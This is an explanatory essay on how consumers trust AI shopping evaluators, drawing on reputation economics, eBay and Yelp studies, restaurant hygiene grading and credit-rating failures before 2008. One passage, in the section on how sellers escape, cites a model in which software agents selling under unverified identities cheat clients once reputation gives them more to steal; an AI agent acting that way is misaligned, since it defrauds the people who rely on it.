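# Consumer trust in AI evaluators: what replaces brand reputation and how it could be abused

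## How buyers judge products they cannot inspect

An AI evaluator is an AI system that compares, ranks, recommends or buys products on a person's behalf. ChatGPT acts as one when somebody asks it which mattress to buy. Anyone who follows its answer is trusting both the system and its AI provider, the company that runs it and decides its instructions and business model. Before such systems existed, buyers put much of this trust in the seller's brand.

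Mattresses are hard to judge in a shop. A buyer who lies on one for ten minutes learns little about how it will feel in its third year, and she can't see the foam and springs under the cover. Twenty years ago she might have paid somewhat more for the brand her parents owned without thinking further. Today she can tell a chatbot her budget, her weight and that she has a bad back, and get a few recommendations with a reason for each, perhaps including a company she has never heard of. She still can't see inside the mattress, so she relies on the chatbot's word instead of the brand's reputation.

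### Lemons and brands

Economists have a standard account of what goes wrong when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Akerlof, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), built it around used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. A summary of the argument on adambrown.info puts numbers to it. Suppose half the used cars for sale are lemons, worth $1,200 to a buyer, and half are good cars, worth $2,400. Each seller knows which kind she has, and buyers know only the proportions. A buyer will therefore pay at most the average:

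0.5 × $1,200 + 0.5 × $2,400 = $1,800

Owners of good cars want more than $1,800, so they keep their cars. Only lemons remain on sale, and once buyers realize this, the price settles between $1,000 and $1,200.

This hurts honest buyers and sellers. If the owner of a good car would accept $2,000, a sale at $2,200 would leave her and the buyer each $200 better off, but it never happens because she can't prove the car is good. The harm depends on what share of the cars are good. On the same assumption, good cars stay on the market only if they make up at least two thirds of the total, because below that share the average car is worth less than $2,000 to a buyer.

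How much this problem affects a product depends on when the buyer can learn its quality. It barely arises with a search good, such as a shirt or a box of envelopes, which she can check before paying. She learns the quality of an experience good, such as a mattress or a restaurant meal, only by using it. She cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. These categories are points on a scale, and one product can have features at several of them. A pressure cooker's capacity is on the box, and its owner learns within a month how well it cooks, but most owners never learn whether the safety valve would hold in a rare fault.

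Financial advice is among the hardest products to judge, because a saver sees what her money earned but can't easily tell whether better advice would have earned more. Certified financial planners in the United States have a legal responsibility to give the most fitting advice, but AI tools do not, Fortune (2026) reports. Even so, about one in three Americans would consider AI recommendations on credit cards, insurance or stocks very or completely trustworthy, according to the polling company Ipsos (2026).

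A brand lets buyers draw on the experience of earlier customers. Someone who knows nothing about foam can still learn from how a company's previous mattresses turned out, but an unmarked mattress has no such record. The brand also gives the seller something to lose if quality is poor. Warranties help by making the seller share the risk, and certificates help by letting buyers rely on an outside inspector. Brands are weakest for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use, because earlier customers' satisfaction is then poor evidence of quality.

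### Informing, recommending, buying

Buyers can delegate more or less of a purchase to an AI evaluator. At the lowest level of delegation, the evaluator presents prices, specifications and reviewers' opinions, and the buyer chooses. At the next level, it recommends one or a few products, and the buyer accepts or declines. At the highest level, it makes the purchase itself, and an evaluator that can do this is called a shopping agent.

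All of this is on the market. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) lists an AI-powered shopping cart from Google, Meta's Muse, which searches for products and prepares purchases for the user to approve, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets eligible users pay through an AI agent. The approval step keeps Muse just below the highest degree. The lower boundary is also unclear, because a table comparing five mattresses looks like plain information even though someone or something has already excluded several hundred others.

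People grow warier of AI as they hand it more of the purchase. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 US adults by Visa and Morning Consult, 61% were comfortable letting AI compare prices and 54% letting it suggest gifts, but only 23% would trust generative AI with the payment, as Money Talks News reports in *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (2026). Ipsos finds that most shoppers would decide whether to let an AI agent buy something based on its price or the type of product.

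The buyer can't inspect the quality of an AI evaluator's recommendation either. After a month she knows whether the mattress suits her, but not which mattresses the evaluator left out or whether one of them would have suited her better for $300 less. So even when the product is an experience good, the advice is close to a credence good. A friend's advice has the same problem, although a friend rarely earns anything from the sale.

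### Who pays whom

Four parties can have a stake in the sale of the mattress: the buyer, the seller, a marketplace such as Amazon, and the AI provider. In the older arrangement, the buyer pays the seller, often through the marketplace, which keeps a share.

An AI provider may earn money from buyers' subscriptions, or from sellers who pay for advertising or a commission on each sale. Some providers are marketplaces that build an assistant into their own shop and have an interest in keeping the sale there. McKinsey's *Europe's agentic commerce moment* separates general-purpose assistants, retailers' own bots and independent shopping agents because their incentives and economic models differ. Sellers' money has already reached the recommendations through Google's Direct Offers pilot, which lets brands place promotions inside them. McKinsey describes the pilot as an early experiment.

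Many users seem willing to let advertising influence an AI assistant's recommendations if the assistant is free. PSE Consulting, a payments consultancy, asked 4,250 people who already shop with AI which kind of assistant they would prefer. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that 43% would choose a free one with recommendations influenced by advertising, and 27% would pay for an impartial one.

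PSE's managing director argues in TechRadar's *AI shopping is changing discovery* that marketplaces still provide payment, delivery and protection against bad sellers. He also says that 55% of survey respondents expect to use marketplaces more as AI spreads. If he is right, an AI provider can decide which mattress someone buys without being involved in the refund.

### How far trust has moved

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. It draws on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. Pew is non-partisan and sells nothing to retailers, so the survey is a good baseline, but it covers AI use in general. Most of the numbers on shopping come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

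Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed more than 13,000 consumers in 12 countries in 2026 and found that 31% use AI at some point in a purchase, roughly triple the share 18 months earlier. EMARKETER's *Trust in AI recommendations gives challenger brands a new path to credibility* reports from the same research that 20% "completely trust" AI tools, the same share as for expert advice and one percentage point more than for friends and family. BCG's own report puts the figure for AI at 30%. Because the two figures conflict, they support only a rough estimate of between a fifth and a third. Most respondents don't completely trust AI by either figure, and more than half don't fully trust any source of information.

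The same report also says that 13% of consumers already purchase whatever AI recommends. It appears to get this figure by multiplying two others. BCG's press release counts 19% of consumers as "AI loyalists", who rely on AI regularly when deciding what to buy, and says that 70% of them end up buying products it recommends (0.19 × 0.70 is about 0.13). That is a much weaker claim than saying they buy whatever AI recommends.

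PSE Consulting's survey suggests far less deference to AI assistants. In March 2026, respondents in the UK, the US, France and Germany were asked what mainly decides their choice among an assistant's recommendations. 14% said they simply follow the top one and 32% named price, according to the company release in The Green Sheet, *Price comparison drives AI shopping, consumers still select merchant brands they know* (2026). Recognising the seller's brand mattered to 89%, and customer reviews to 92%. France was the most trusting of the three European countries, with 21% following the top recommendation.

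BCG's 13% is a share of all consumers, while PSE's 14% is a share of those who already shop with AI, so the similar figures don't show that the two sources agree. In the developed markets that BCG covered, 26% of people use AI in their purchases and 10% buy on its recommendation. That is nearly four in ten AI users, compared with PSE's 14%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the questions asked. Someone who asks an AI assistant for five pressure cookers and buys the cheapest has chosen on price in PSE's terms and bought on an AI recommendation in BCG's. Both descriptions are accurate, because she made the final choice from a shortlist the AI drew up. The shortlist matters a great deal, since BCG estimates that in about 63% of AI-assisted purchases, AI introduced people to brands they would not otherwise have considered. In PSE's survey, 68% would consider an unfamiliar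 seller that an assistant recommended, but only after checking reviews and ratings.

McKinsey, another management consultancy, headlined its 2026 research *Consumers don't trust AI advice. They turn to it anyway*. Among Gen Z, 28% use generative AI for shopping, compared with 16% of baby boomers. The distrust in the headline is based on a trust level below 40%, which is a net score, meaning the percentage who trust a source minus the percentage who don't. If nobody were undecided, a net score of 35 would mean that 67.5% trust the source and 32.5% don't. Every source on the chart in McKinsey's *State of the Consumer 2026* (2026) has a positive score, so more people trust AI advice than distrust it.

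The ranking of sources is the more reliable result. McKinsey's *From likes to buys* shows that generative AI and social media rank below friends, sales assistants, ordinary web search and brands' own websites for product research. Boomers shop with AI less than Gen Z but trust it more, so younger people seem to use these tools for some reason other than a high opinion of the advice, perhaps convenience.

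Other surveys scatter widely, and the scatter follows the wording and the choice of respondents:

- More than 60% of US consumers who had recently used AI in a purchase expressed high trust in it, in BCG data that EMARKETER cites in *Consumer trust in genAI is reshaping the path to purchase*. The same article cites the IAB, an advertising trade body, which found that 46% of shoppers fully trust AI recommendations and 89% check them before buying.
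- Among US shoppers in general, 23% named AI assistants as a trusted source of shopping recommendations, the lowest share for any source, in an April 2026 survey by the e-commerce analytics firm Profitero that EMARKETER's *Shoppers ask AI for help but don't trust its advice* reports.
- Just 2% of US consumers would buy from an unfamiliar brand on an AI recommendation alone, according to an Idea Grove study in ConsumerAffairs' *How much do you trust AI to recommend product purchases?*.

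The last question sets a very high bar. Few people would buy an unknown brand of mattress on one stranger's say-so either.

Evidence on whether shoppers are turning to AI is mixed. Bank of America found that 72% of Americans don't plan to use AI for holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49% when it asked the same question a year earlier. In the Visa survey for the same season, 65% said they would let AI help. Part of the contradiction may be that some people are willing to use AI but don't plan to. Distrust explains only some of the reluctance. Of those not planning to use AI, 26% told Bank of America that they don't trust its recommendations, while 42% gave personal or ethical reasons and 37% said it makes gift-giving less personal. As Sataua notes, the bank has no data on whether people actually use AI less, and Adobe expects traffic from AI tools to US retail sites to rise 130% this season.

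Many users of AI evaluators also seem to trust the answers without much trusting the companies behind them. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives AI companies a net score of −14 among Americans for using AI responsibly, slightly worse than the −11 for retailers. A loyal mattress buyer, by contrast, trusted the product because she trusted the company that made it.

Several of the firms behind these numbers sell services to brands, and their findings tend to suit what they sell. BCG, which advises companies on growth, warns that brands that have not audited their presence in AI answers may drop out of consideration. Idea Grove, a public relations agency, found that shoppers look for reviews and media coverage, which favors its business. These interests differ, so they don't bias all the evidence in one direction, but they are a reason to prefer the plainer counts of use over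 the dramatic claims about trust. The trust figures also all measure stated trust. Shoppers who tell a pollster that they always check may not do so when they buy, and only experiments that observe people acting on AI advice can show how often that happens.

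## How reputation disciplines sellers

A mattress company that switches to cheaper foam profits from the switch until its customers find out. Often the main deterrent is the business it would then lose. Reputational discipline is the pressure this threat puts on a company to behave well. Its strength depends on how much the future business is worth relative to what the company can save by cheating, and a small economic model shows how to compare the two.

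### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them. In their model, managers care only about money, and buyers can't judge quality before they pay. But if a firm cheats any buyer, all buyers know by the next time they shop, and they never buy from it again.

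The threat of losing every customer deters a firm from cheating only if the firm profits from honest sales. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, the firm makes no profit on those sales and so loses nothing when they stop. The price must therefore exceed cost by enough to make keeping a good reputation worth more than cheating once. This margin is the quality premium.

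Take olive oil, with invented numbers. A bottle of good oil costs $8 to produce and a bottle of diluted oil costs $5, so diluting saves D = $3 a bottle. Each customer buys one bottle a year, and the producer earns a margin of m on an honest bottle. If she dilutes this year's oil, she gains an extra $3 a bottle now and loses m every year from next year onwards. At an interest rate of r, a payment of m every year forever is worth m/r today. Honesty therefore pays if

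m/r ≥ D, which is the same as m ≥ rD

With r at 10%, the premium must be at least 0.10 × $3 = $0.30. The producer does better by selling real oil if the price is $8.30 or more. At $8.20 she does better by diluting the oil, so buyers who understand her incentive won't pay that price.

Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980) reached the same formula by also considering how a newcomer gets started. (The journal version is *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983).) Buyers have no reason to trust a new producer, so she has to sell her first good bottle for $5, at a loss of $3. After that she earns $0.30 a year, a 10% return on the $3. The premium looks like excess profit only if you ignore the cost of building the reputation. Firms in Klein and Leffler's model make a similar investment in signs, logos and advertising, which become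 worthless if the brand name does. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral that a firm forfeits if it cheats.

Their full model also lets a cheating firm produce more while the high price lasts, but this rarely changes the conclusion. At 5% interest, some premium will still keep the firm honest unless cheating would lead it to expand output by more than 20 times. A known closing date is a bigger problem. In its last year a firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who expect this refuse to pay the premium. The firm then has no future premium to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. If buyers know only that the firm will close someday, the premium can still keep it honest.

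### When cheating may go unnoticed

Few people can taste a little sunflower oil in their olive oil. Suppose that buyers have only a chance d of discovering the dilution each year, and that whatever they miss in that year never comes to light. The producer still gains D for certain, but she now loses her future margin only with probability d. Honesty pays if

d × m/r ≥ D, which is the same as m ≥ rD/d

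At d = 0.1, the premium rises to 0.10 × $3 / 0.1 = $3, and the price rises from $8.30 to $11. Shapiro makes the same adjustment, dividing the interest rate by the probability that buyers observe the true quality. If that probability were one in a hundred, the premium would be $30 and the oil would cost $38. Klein and Leffler note that the required premium can exceed what the better quality is worth to buyers, in which case nobody sells it. Many credence goods are close to the point where this happens, and the result is much like Akerlof's market for lemons.

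Quality can bring a seller more customers as well as higher prices. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models buyers who judge a product imperfectly even after using it. In the model, good firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

The delay before punishment matters as well. Suppose cheaper foam saves a company $100 on a mattress, and the owner always notices but doesn't replace the mattress for ten years. If she tells nobody, the company loses only her future purchases. Interest of 10% a year compounds to about 159% over ten years, so the premium must be about $159 to deter the company from using the cheaper foam. If she writes a review that all of next year's buyers read, the delay is only one year and a premium of $10 is enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much sellers and buyers can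 gain from a shared record. A restaurant chain has a similar advantage, because a traveler who will never return to one branch may well eat at another, which makes them a repeat customer of the chain.

A legal minimum standard also lowers the price premium that reputation requires. If the law banned any oil that cost less than $7 to produce, diluting to the legal limit would save only $1, and the premium would fall to a third of what it was. Shapiro adds that such a standard hurts people who would have preferred the cheaper product.

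### What discipline requires

Klein and Leffler's assumptions amount to four conditions for reputation to discipline sellers. Somebody has to detect the bad quality, buyers have to attribute it to the right firm, the record has to follow that firm, and buyers have to be able to stop buying from it.

Detection depends on buyers sharing what they notice, as well as on each buyer's ability to notice it. Cheating becomes more profitable if buyers talk to each other only sometimes, forget what they heard, or are replaced by newcomers who never heard it. Klein and Leffler suggest that large firms have an advantage here, since a buyer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from the same firm.

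Reputation disciplines sellers less well when several firms handle a product, because buyers may not know which one to blame for a defect. Coors sold unpasteurized beer that needed refrigeration. A shop that saved money by not refrigerating it would have damaged Coors's reputation more than its own. Coors appears to have used exclusive territories and resale price rules, which Klein and Leffler explain as a way to give distributors and shops enough profit to make careful handling worthwhile. If buyers can't identify the producer at all, a producer that cuts quality keeps all the savings while the damage to reputation spreads across the industry.

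The model also assumes that a firm caught cheating can't return to the industry under a new name, and that buyers can choose whom to deal with. If half of a seller's customers had nowhere else to go, getting caught would cost it at most half of its future margin, and the required premium would at least double.

### What buyers pay for a good record

eBay was a natural place to measure all this, because strangers there bought goods they couldn't inspect and could see every seller's score. Ordinary sales data are hard to interpret, however. Sellers with long records also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster, so a higher price may have little to do with the record.

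Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He assembled matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own identity and which to sell under one of seven new ones. He gave buyers the same service either way. Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established identity, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The established identity sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new ones.

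The 95% confidence interval on the 8.1% estimate runs from just below zero to about 18%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the effect may also come from returning customers rather than the public score. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had previously left feedback for the dealer made up 24% of bidders under his established identity and 11% under the new ones.

The researchers then gave some of the new identities one or two negative ratings and sold another 35 matched pairs. They detected no effect on what buyers would pay, though the sample was small. Buyers had good reason to care about these ratings. In an earlier set of eBay transactions, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record drew a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for those with one previous blemish. The researchers' best guess is that most buyers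 looked only at the net score on the listing and didn't click through to the details.

Evidence from ordinary sales fits that explanation. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004) combined eBay sellers' feedback histories with transaction prices. According to a summary by Resnick and colleagues, the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003, although anyone who clicked could already find the information. Other eBay studies had mixed results. One on collectible coins found that going from two negative ratings to three cut the price by 11%, while one on golf clubs found no significant effect.

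None of this shows that an 8% premium is enough to keep sellers honest. Resnick and colleagues didn't have the two numbers needed to apply the formula, which are how much an eBay dealer could make by cheating and how often he could do it before buyers caught on. A small premium could still be enough for a dealer who sells dozens of lots a week, since he collects it on each one.

In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, Luca (2011) tested the effect of reputation on a larger scale, using restaurants' Yelp ratings and revenue records from Washington State. Yelp rounds each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.24 appears as three stars and 3.26 as three and a half, even though diners' opinions of the two restaurants are almost identical. Luca used these thresholds to isolate the effect of the stars and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%.

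*HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (Harvard Magazine, 2011) reports that ratings affected business at independent restaurants but not at chains, based on data it describes as covering all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009. The most likely reason is that diners already know what a chain serves. Yelp gave diners some of the information about unknown restaurants that brands had given them about chains, and chains lost market share. This is a small precedent for what happens when buyers get a new source of advice about quality.

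### Whether sellers respond

Higher prices and revenue show that buyers reward a good record, but not that sellers improve their products to get one. The best-known evidence on whether they do comes from Los Angeles County, where a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens in November 1997. From January 1998, the county gave every restaurant it inspected a hygiene grade card, and a growing number of its cities required restaurants to display the card in their windows.

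Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%.

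Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. But the hospital finding did not hold up when the researchers collected data for a much longer period.

Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards. Cases in Los Angeles were already falling in 1996 and kept falling through 1999. They also fell in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California,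 as though those areas had introduced the cards, they found almost the same apparent effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stand by their conclusion. They still find a pronounced decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They concede that the decline is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved restaurants nearby. That is possible, but the outbreak is the better explanation, because an effect on nearby restaurants would not explain why the decline began before the rules existed or why Orange County improved more than Los Angeles did.

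Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue result is unaffected, but the rise in scores is now harder to interpret, because the hospital data were the main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner. Inspectors may also have grown more lenient over time. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports some evidence of this, along with grade inflation in San Diego.

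*Digitizing Disclosure* offers some further support from a later project in San Francisco, in which Yelp posted the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and a prominent alert on the worst of them cut intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests they cleaned up, although this finding too relies on inspectors' judgments. Overall, the evidence that buyers respond to a visible record is much stronger than the evidence that sellers then improve what they sell.

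The outbreak illustrates the attribution problem. Its major source appeared to be a single large egg ranch, but shoppers couldn't tell which eggs came from there, and five counties warned the public about raw eggs in general. With the whole industry's sales at risk, egg producers introduced strict safety rules, including testing and vaccination. Reputation did discipline producers in a way, but only after one ranch's failure had threatened them all.

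### How sellers escape

An eBay seller with a bad record could register again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this problem. Resnick and colleagues explain that buyers have to put sellers with no feedback at some disadvantage, because otherwise sellers could escape any punishment by starting over. Honest newcomers therefore face that disadvantage too. Cabral and Hortacsu's model predicts that sellers with worse records are more likely to leave, possibly to return under another name. It also predicts that some sellers will build up a good record by buying, because eBay counted feedback from both purchases and sales. Their data are broadly consistent with these predictions.

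If the olive oil producer has a one in ten chance of being caught cheating, she stays honest only if being caught would cost her at least $30 for every $3 she saves. A $3 premium at 10% interest is worth $30, so it is just enough to keep her honest. But if she can set up under a new name and win back buyers' trust for a total of $10, including lost profits, she can lose at most $10, so she cheats.

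*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) extends this reasoning to software agents that sell services under identities with no verified owner. In the paper's model, a better reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal at once. One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves, which makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive.

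Sellers can also fake the record. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas studied businesses that post fake Yelp reviews of themselves or their competitors. Based on the revenue results, an extra half star would be worth roughly $25,000 to $45,000 a year to a restaurant with annual sales of $1 million, and a restaurant just below a rounding threshold needs only a few good reviews to get it. Fake praise lowers d by hiding bad quality. Fake criticism is arguably worse because it punishes a restaurant that did nothing wrong, which reduces the reward for honesty.

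Even genuine ratings can be too positive. In data cited by Resnick and colleagues, eBay sellers received negative feedback on only 1% of transactions, and only about half of buyers left any feedback. A 98% positive record sounds excellent to someone who doesn't know that the norm is 99%. Ratings are still useful despite this bias. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model of ratings to eBay data and a survey, and estimated that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type is above 95%. The postcard buyers who seem never to have clicked on the feedback page were making much less use of the ratings than they could have.

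The oldest way for a seller to escape this discipline is to cut quality while trading on a name that earlier good work made valuable, which Shapiro calls milking the reputation. It requires no deception about the record. Suppose the olive oil producer charges a premium of $4 and faces a one in ten chance of discovery. At 10% interest, a premium of $3 is enough to keep her honest. She then sells the company to an investor who wants a return of 20% a year. His threshold is 0.20 × $3 / 0.1 = $6, which is more than the $4 premium, so he dilutes the oil, although the brand, the customers and the price haven't changed. Loyal customers are the most likely to be fooled, because they rely on years of good bottles. Shapiro finds that buyers who revise their opinions slowly have the same effect on the premium as quality that is hard to detect, so forgiving a trusted brand makes milking it more profitable.

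### Premiums that come from advertising

Much of what people pay for a brand may have nothing to do with quality. They may pay extra for a name they know from advertising when an unadvertised product is just as good.

Klein and Leffler argue that advertising can support quality even when it contains no information about the product. A firm that spends heavily on its name can recover the money only through a premium on future sales, and it loses that premium if it cheats. On this view, a celebrity endorsement is useful because it is visibly expensive, whether or not the celebrity uses the product. They claim that an expensive brand of aspirin is likely to be better than an unadvertised one "because it is expensive". As evidence, they note that generics had 7% of the regular aspirin market but only 1% of the market for children's aspirin, where parents presumably worry more about quality.

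The market shares show that parents were willing to pay for reassurance, but not that the branded pills were any better. There is also a theoretical problem, which Klein and Leffler acknowledge in a footnote. An earlier paper by Schmalensee had shown that if buyers assume heavily advertised products are the best, the heaviest advertisers may be "fly-by-night" producers selling the lowest quality. Klein and Leffler's theory avoids this problem only if buyers can roughly judge how much a firm has spent on its name and whether that exceeds what it could gain by cheating. They argue that crude rules of thumb learned from experience may be enough, which seems optimistic for products that buyers learn little about from experience.

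A brand's price premium disciplines its owner if the premium would disappear when quality fell. A brand of olive oil that people buy for the taste would lose its premium soon after the taste changed. A premium that rests on a pleasant image, for a product whose quality nobody can judge, could survive years of cost-cutting, so it gives the owner little reason to be careful. Aspirin may be a mixture of the two. Few people could tell whether one brand relieves a headache slightly better than another, so advertising could sustain the belief that it does indefinitely. But a contaminated batch could make people visibly ill, and investigators could trace it to the manufacturer. The brand's owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent contamination, even if the tablets work no better than the generic. If a $3 premium is enough to secure that care, a buyer who pays $7 extra gets no extra care for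 the other $4.

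## What earlier paid evaluators did with buyers' trust

Buyers who don't trust a brand can turn to professional evaluators. Investors have used credit ratings for more than a century, and shoppers can consult safety labels and product reviews. These evaluators often get their income from the companies they evaluate. How well they served buyers depended largely on who paid them and whether anybody could check their work.

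### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Even a certifier that never lies may tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) is a study of certifiers that learn the quality of sellers' goods and choose how much to publish. Lizzeri found that a certifier with no competitors often does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

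For example, suppose mattresses cost nothing to make and are worth anything from $0 to $1,000 to a buyer, with every value equally common. The certifier gives the same label to every mattress whose seller pays. Buyers assume that a mattress without the label is worthless, so every seller wants the label, and a labeled mattress sells for the average value of $500. The certifier can therefore charge almost $500 per label and keep nearly all of what buyers spend.

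If the certifier published each mattress's true value instead, sellers of poor mattresses would stop paying. Its most profitable fee would be $250, which only sellers of the better half would pay. The seller of a $500 mattress would keep $250 after the fee, the same as she would get by selling it uncertified alongside the worse half. The certifier would earn an average of $125 per mattress on the market, a quarter of what it earns with the uninformative label. If some mattresses were dangerous, the label would also need the minimum standard to exclude them.

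Buyers in this example pay a fair price on average but learn nothing that helps them choose. Sellers also have no reason to exceed the minimum. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that a certifier has to reveal more if sellers are to invest in quality. It also notes that revealing nothing has one advantage, because nobody then has a reason to bribe the certifier.

Many real labels are about this coarse. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, give firms a pass or fail and typically keep the exact results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets an efficiency standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. This fits the theory, although voluntary labels may be simple just to make them easier to read.

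### When inflated ratings pay

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but he assumed that they follow the disclosure rules they announce. Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, make no such commitment, and Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) reached a much less reassuring result about them in *The Credit Ratings Game*.

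In their model, an issuer (the company selling a security) sees the agency's proposed rating and pays only if it decides to publish it. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency that has found a bad security earns its fee only by calling it good. If the security later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. Like the olive oil producer, the agency cheats if the fee exceeds the future profits at stake multiplied by the chance of being found out.

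The fee depends on how many investors are trusting. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and disregard a rating they expect to be inflated. Trusting investors take it at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and gain little from checking. Suppose the agency has a 10% chance of being found out and would then lose $50 million in future profits, so lying has an expected cost of $5 million. If 40% of investors are trusting, a good rating might be worth $4 million to the issuer, and the agency stays honest. If 60% are trusting, it might be worth $6 million, and the agency lies. Ratings become less reliable in an economic boom, because more investors are trusting and fewer defaults occur to expose bad ratings.

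Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of assumptions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one, because an issuer can ask both for a rating and publish only the one it likes, a practice called ratings shopping. They suggest making issuers pay up front regardless of the rating, and publishing every rating an issuer requests. Up-front payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but it also weakens its reason to do careful work, so someone may need to oversee its methods.

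Commissions create a similar temptation for financial advisers. Economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani have modeled advisers who weigh a commission from the seller against the expected cost of giving unsuitable advice. Suppose an adviser earns an extra $300 for recommending the worse of two funds, and has a 5% chance of facing a complaint that costs her $4,000. Her expected cost is $200, so she recommends the worse fund. Customers who expect this would rather pay her a fee directly, but others think her advice is free and pay for it through the price of the fund.

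### Mortgage ratings before 2008

The credit rating agencies originally charged investors for their ratings, but by the 2000s most of their income came from the issuers whose securities they rated. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, produced about 98% of ratings and collected 90% of the revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate report.

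Much of the rating agencies' new business came from mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments. The claims first in line to be repaid were supposed to earn AAA, the highest rating. AAA investments had historically had an expected loss of less than 0.05%. Levin (2010) reported in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* that the three agencies' annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products like these.

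Moody's alone gave AAA ratings to 45,000 mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, while only six US companies had the same rating, according to the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission at its *Press Event on the Release of the Final Report* (2011). HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes him saying that Moody's gave the rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, and that 83% of the $869 billion it rated AAA that year was later downgraded. Among AAA securities backed by subprime loans, which were made to riskier borrowers, 93% of those issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007 had fallen to junk status by April 2010.

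Some of this was honest error, since the agencies had little data on the new kinds of mortgage and their models badly underestimated defaults. But the agencies also knew about some of the problems and had commercial reasons not to act. In an email Levin quotes, an S&P analyst complained that a new version of a ratings model was late because staff had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". In July 2006 S&P adopted a model that required 40% more protection against losses for some subprime securities, but did not re-rate the securities it had already approved.

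Froeba (2010), who had worked at Moody's, told the inquiry that analysts there lost their jobs for describing risks accurately. He cited a newspaper account of a manager who quadrupled the firm's share of one mortgage market by replacing nearly all the analysts with people willing to use a new method. Statistical studies that Bolton and colleagues review also suggest that the agencies' errors were not just bad luck. When agencies adjusted their models' results, they tended to adjust them upward, and large issuers received more favorable ratings than small ones.

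Investors made this easier. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms had "blindly relied" on the rating agencies. Some investors had little choice but to use the ratings, even if they doubted them, because rules barred certain pension funds from holding anything rated below investment grade and let banks hold less capital against highly rated assets.

### What the failure cost the agencies

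The agencies lost business at first, because the market for new subprime securities dried up after they announced mass downgrades in July 2007. Investors who had relied on the ratings had more trouble recovering their losses from the agencies. One hedge fund bought part of a security that S&P and Moody's had rated AAA in April 2007, although an S&P analyst had written that it was unlikely to perform. Both agencies downgraded it six months later. The fund sued, but its case against the agencies failed because, as Levin explains, the law at the time did not allow private suits against them even for reckless ratings.

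Governments had more success. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states. Together, the settlements equaled less than 40% of the three agencies' 2007 revenue.

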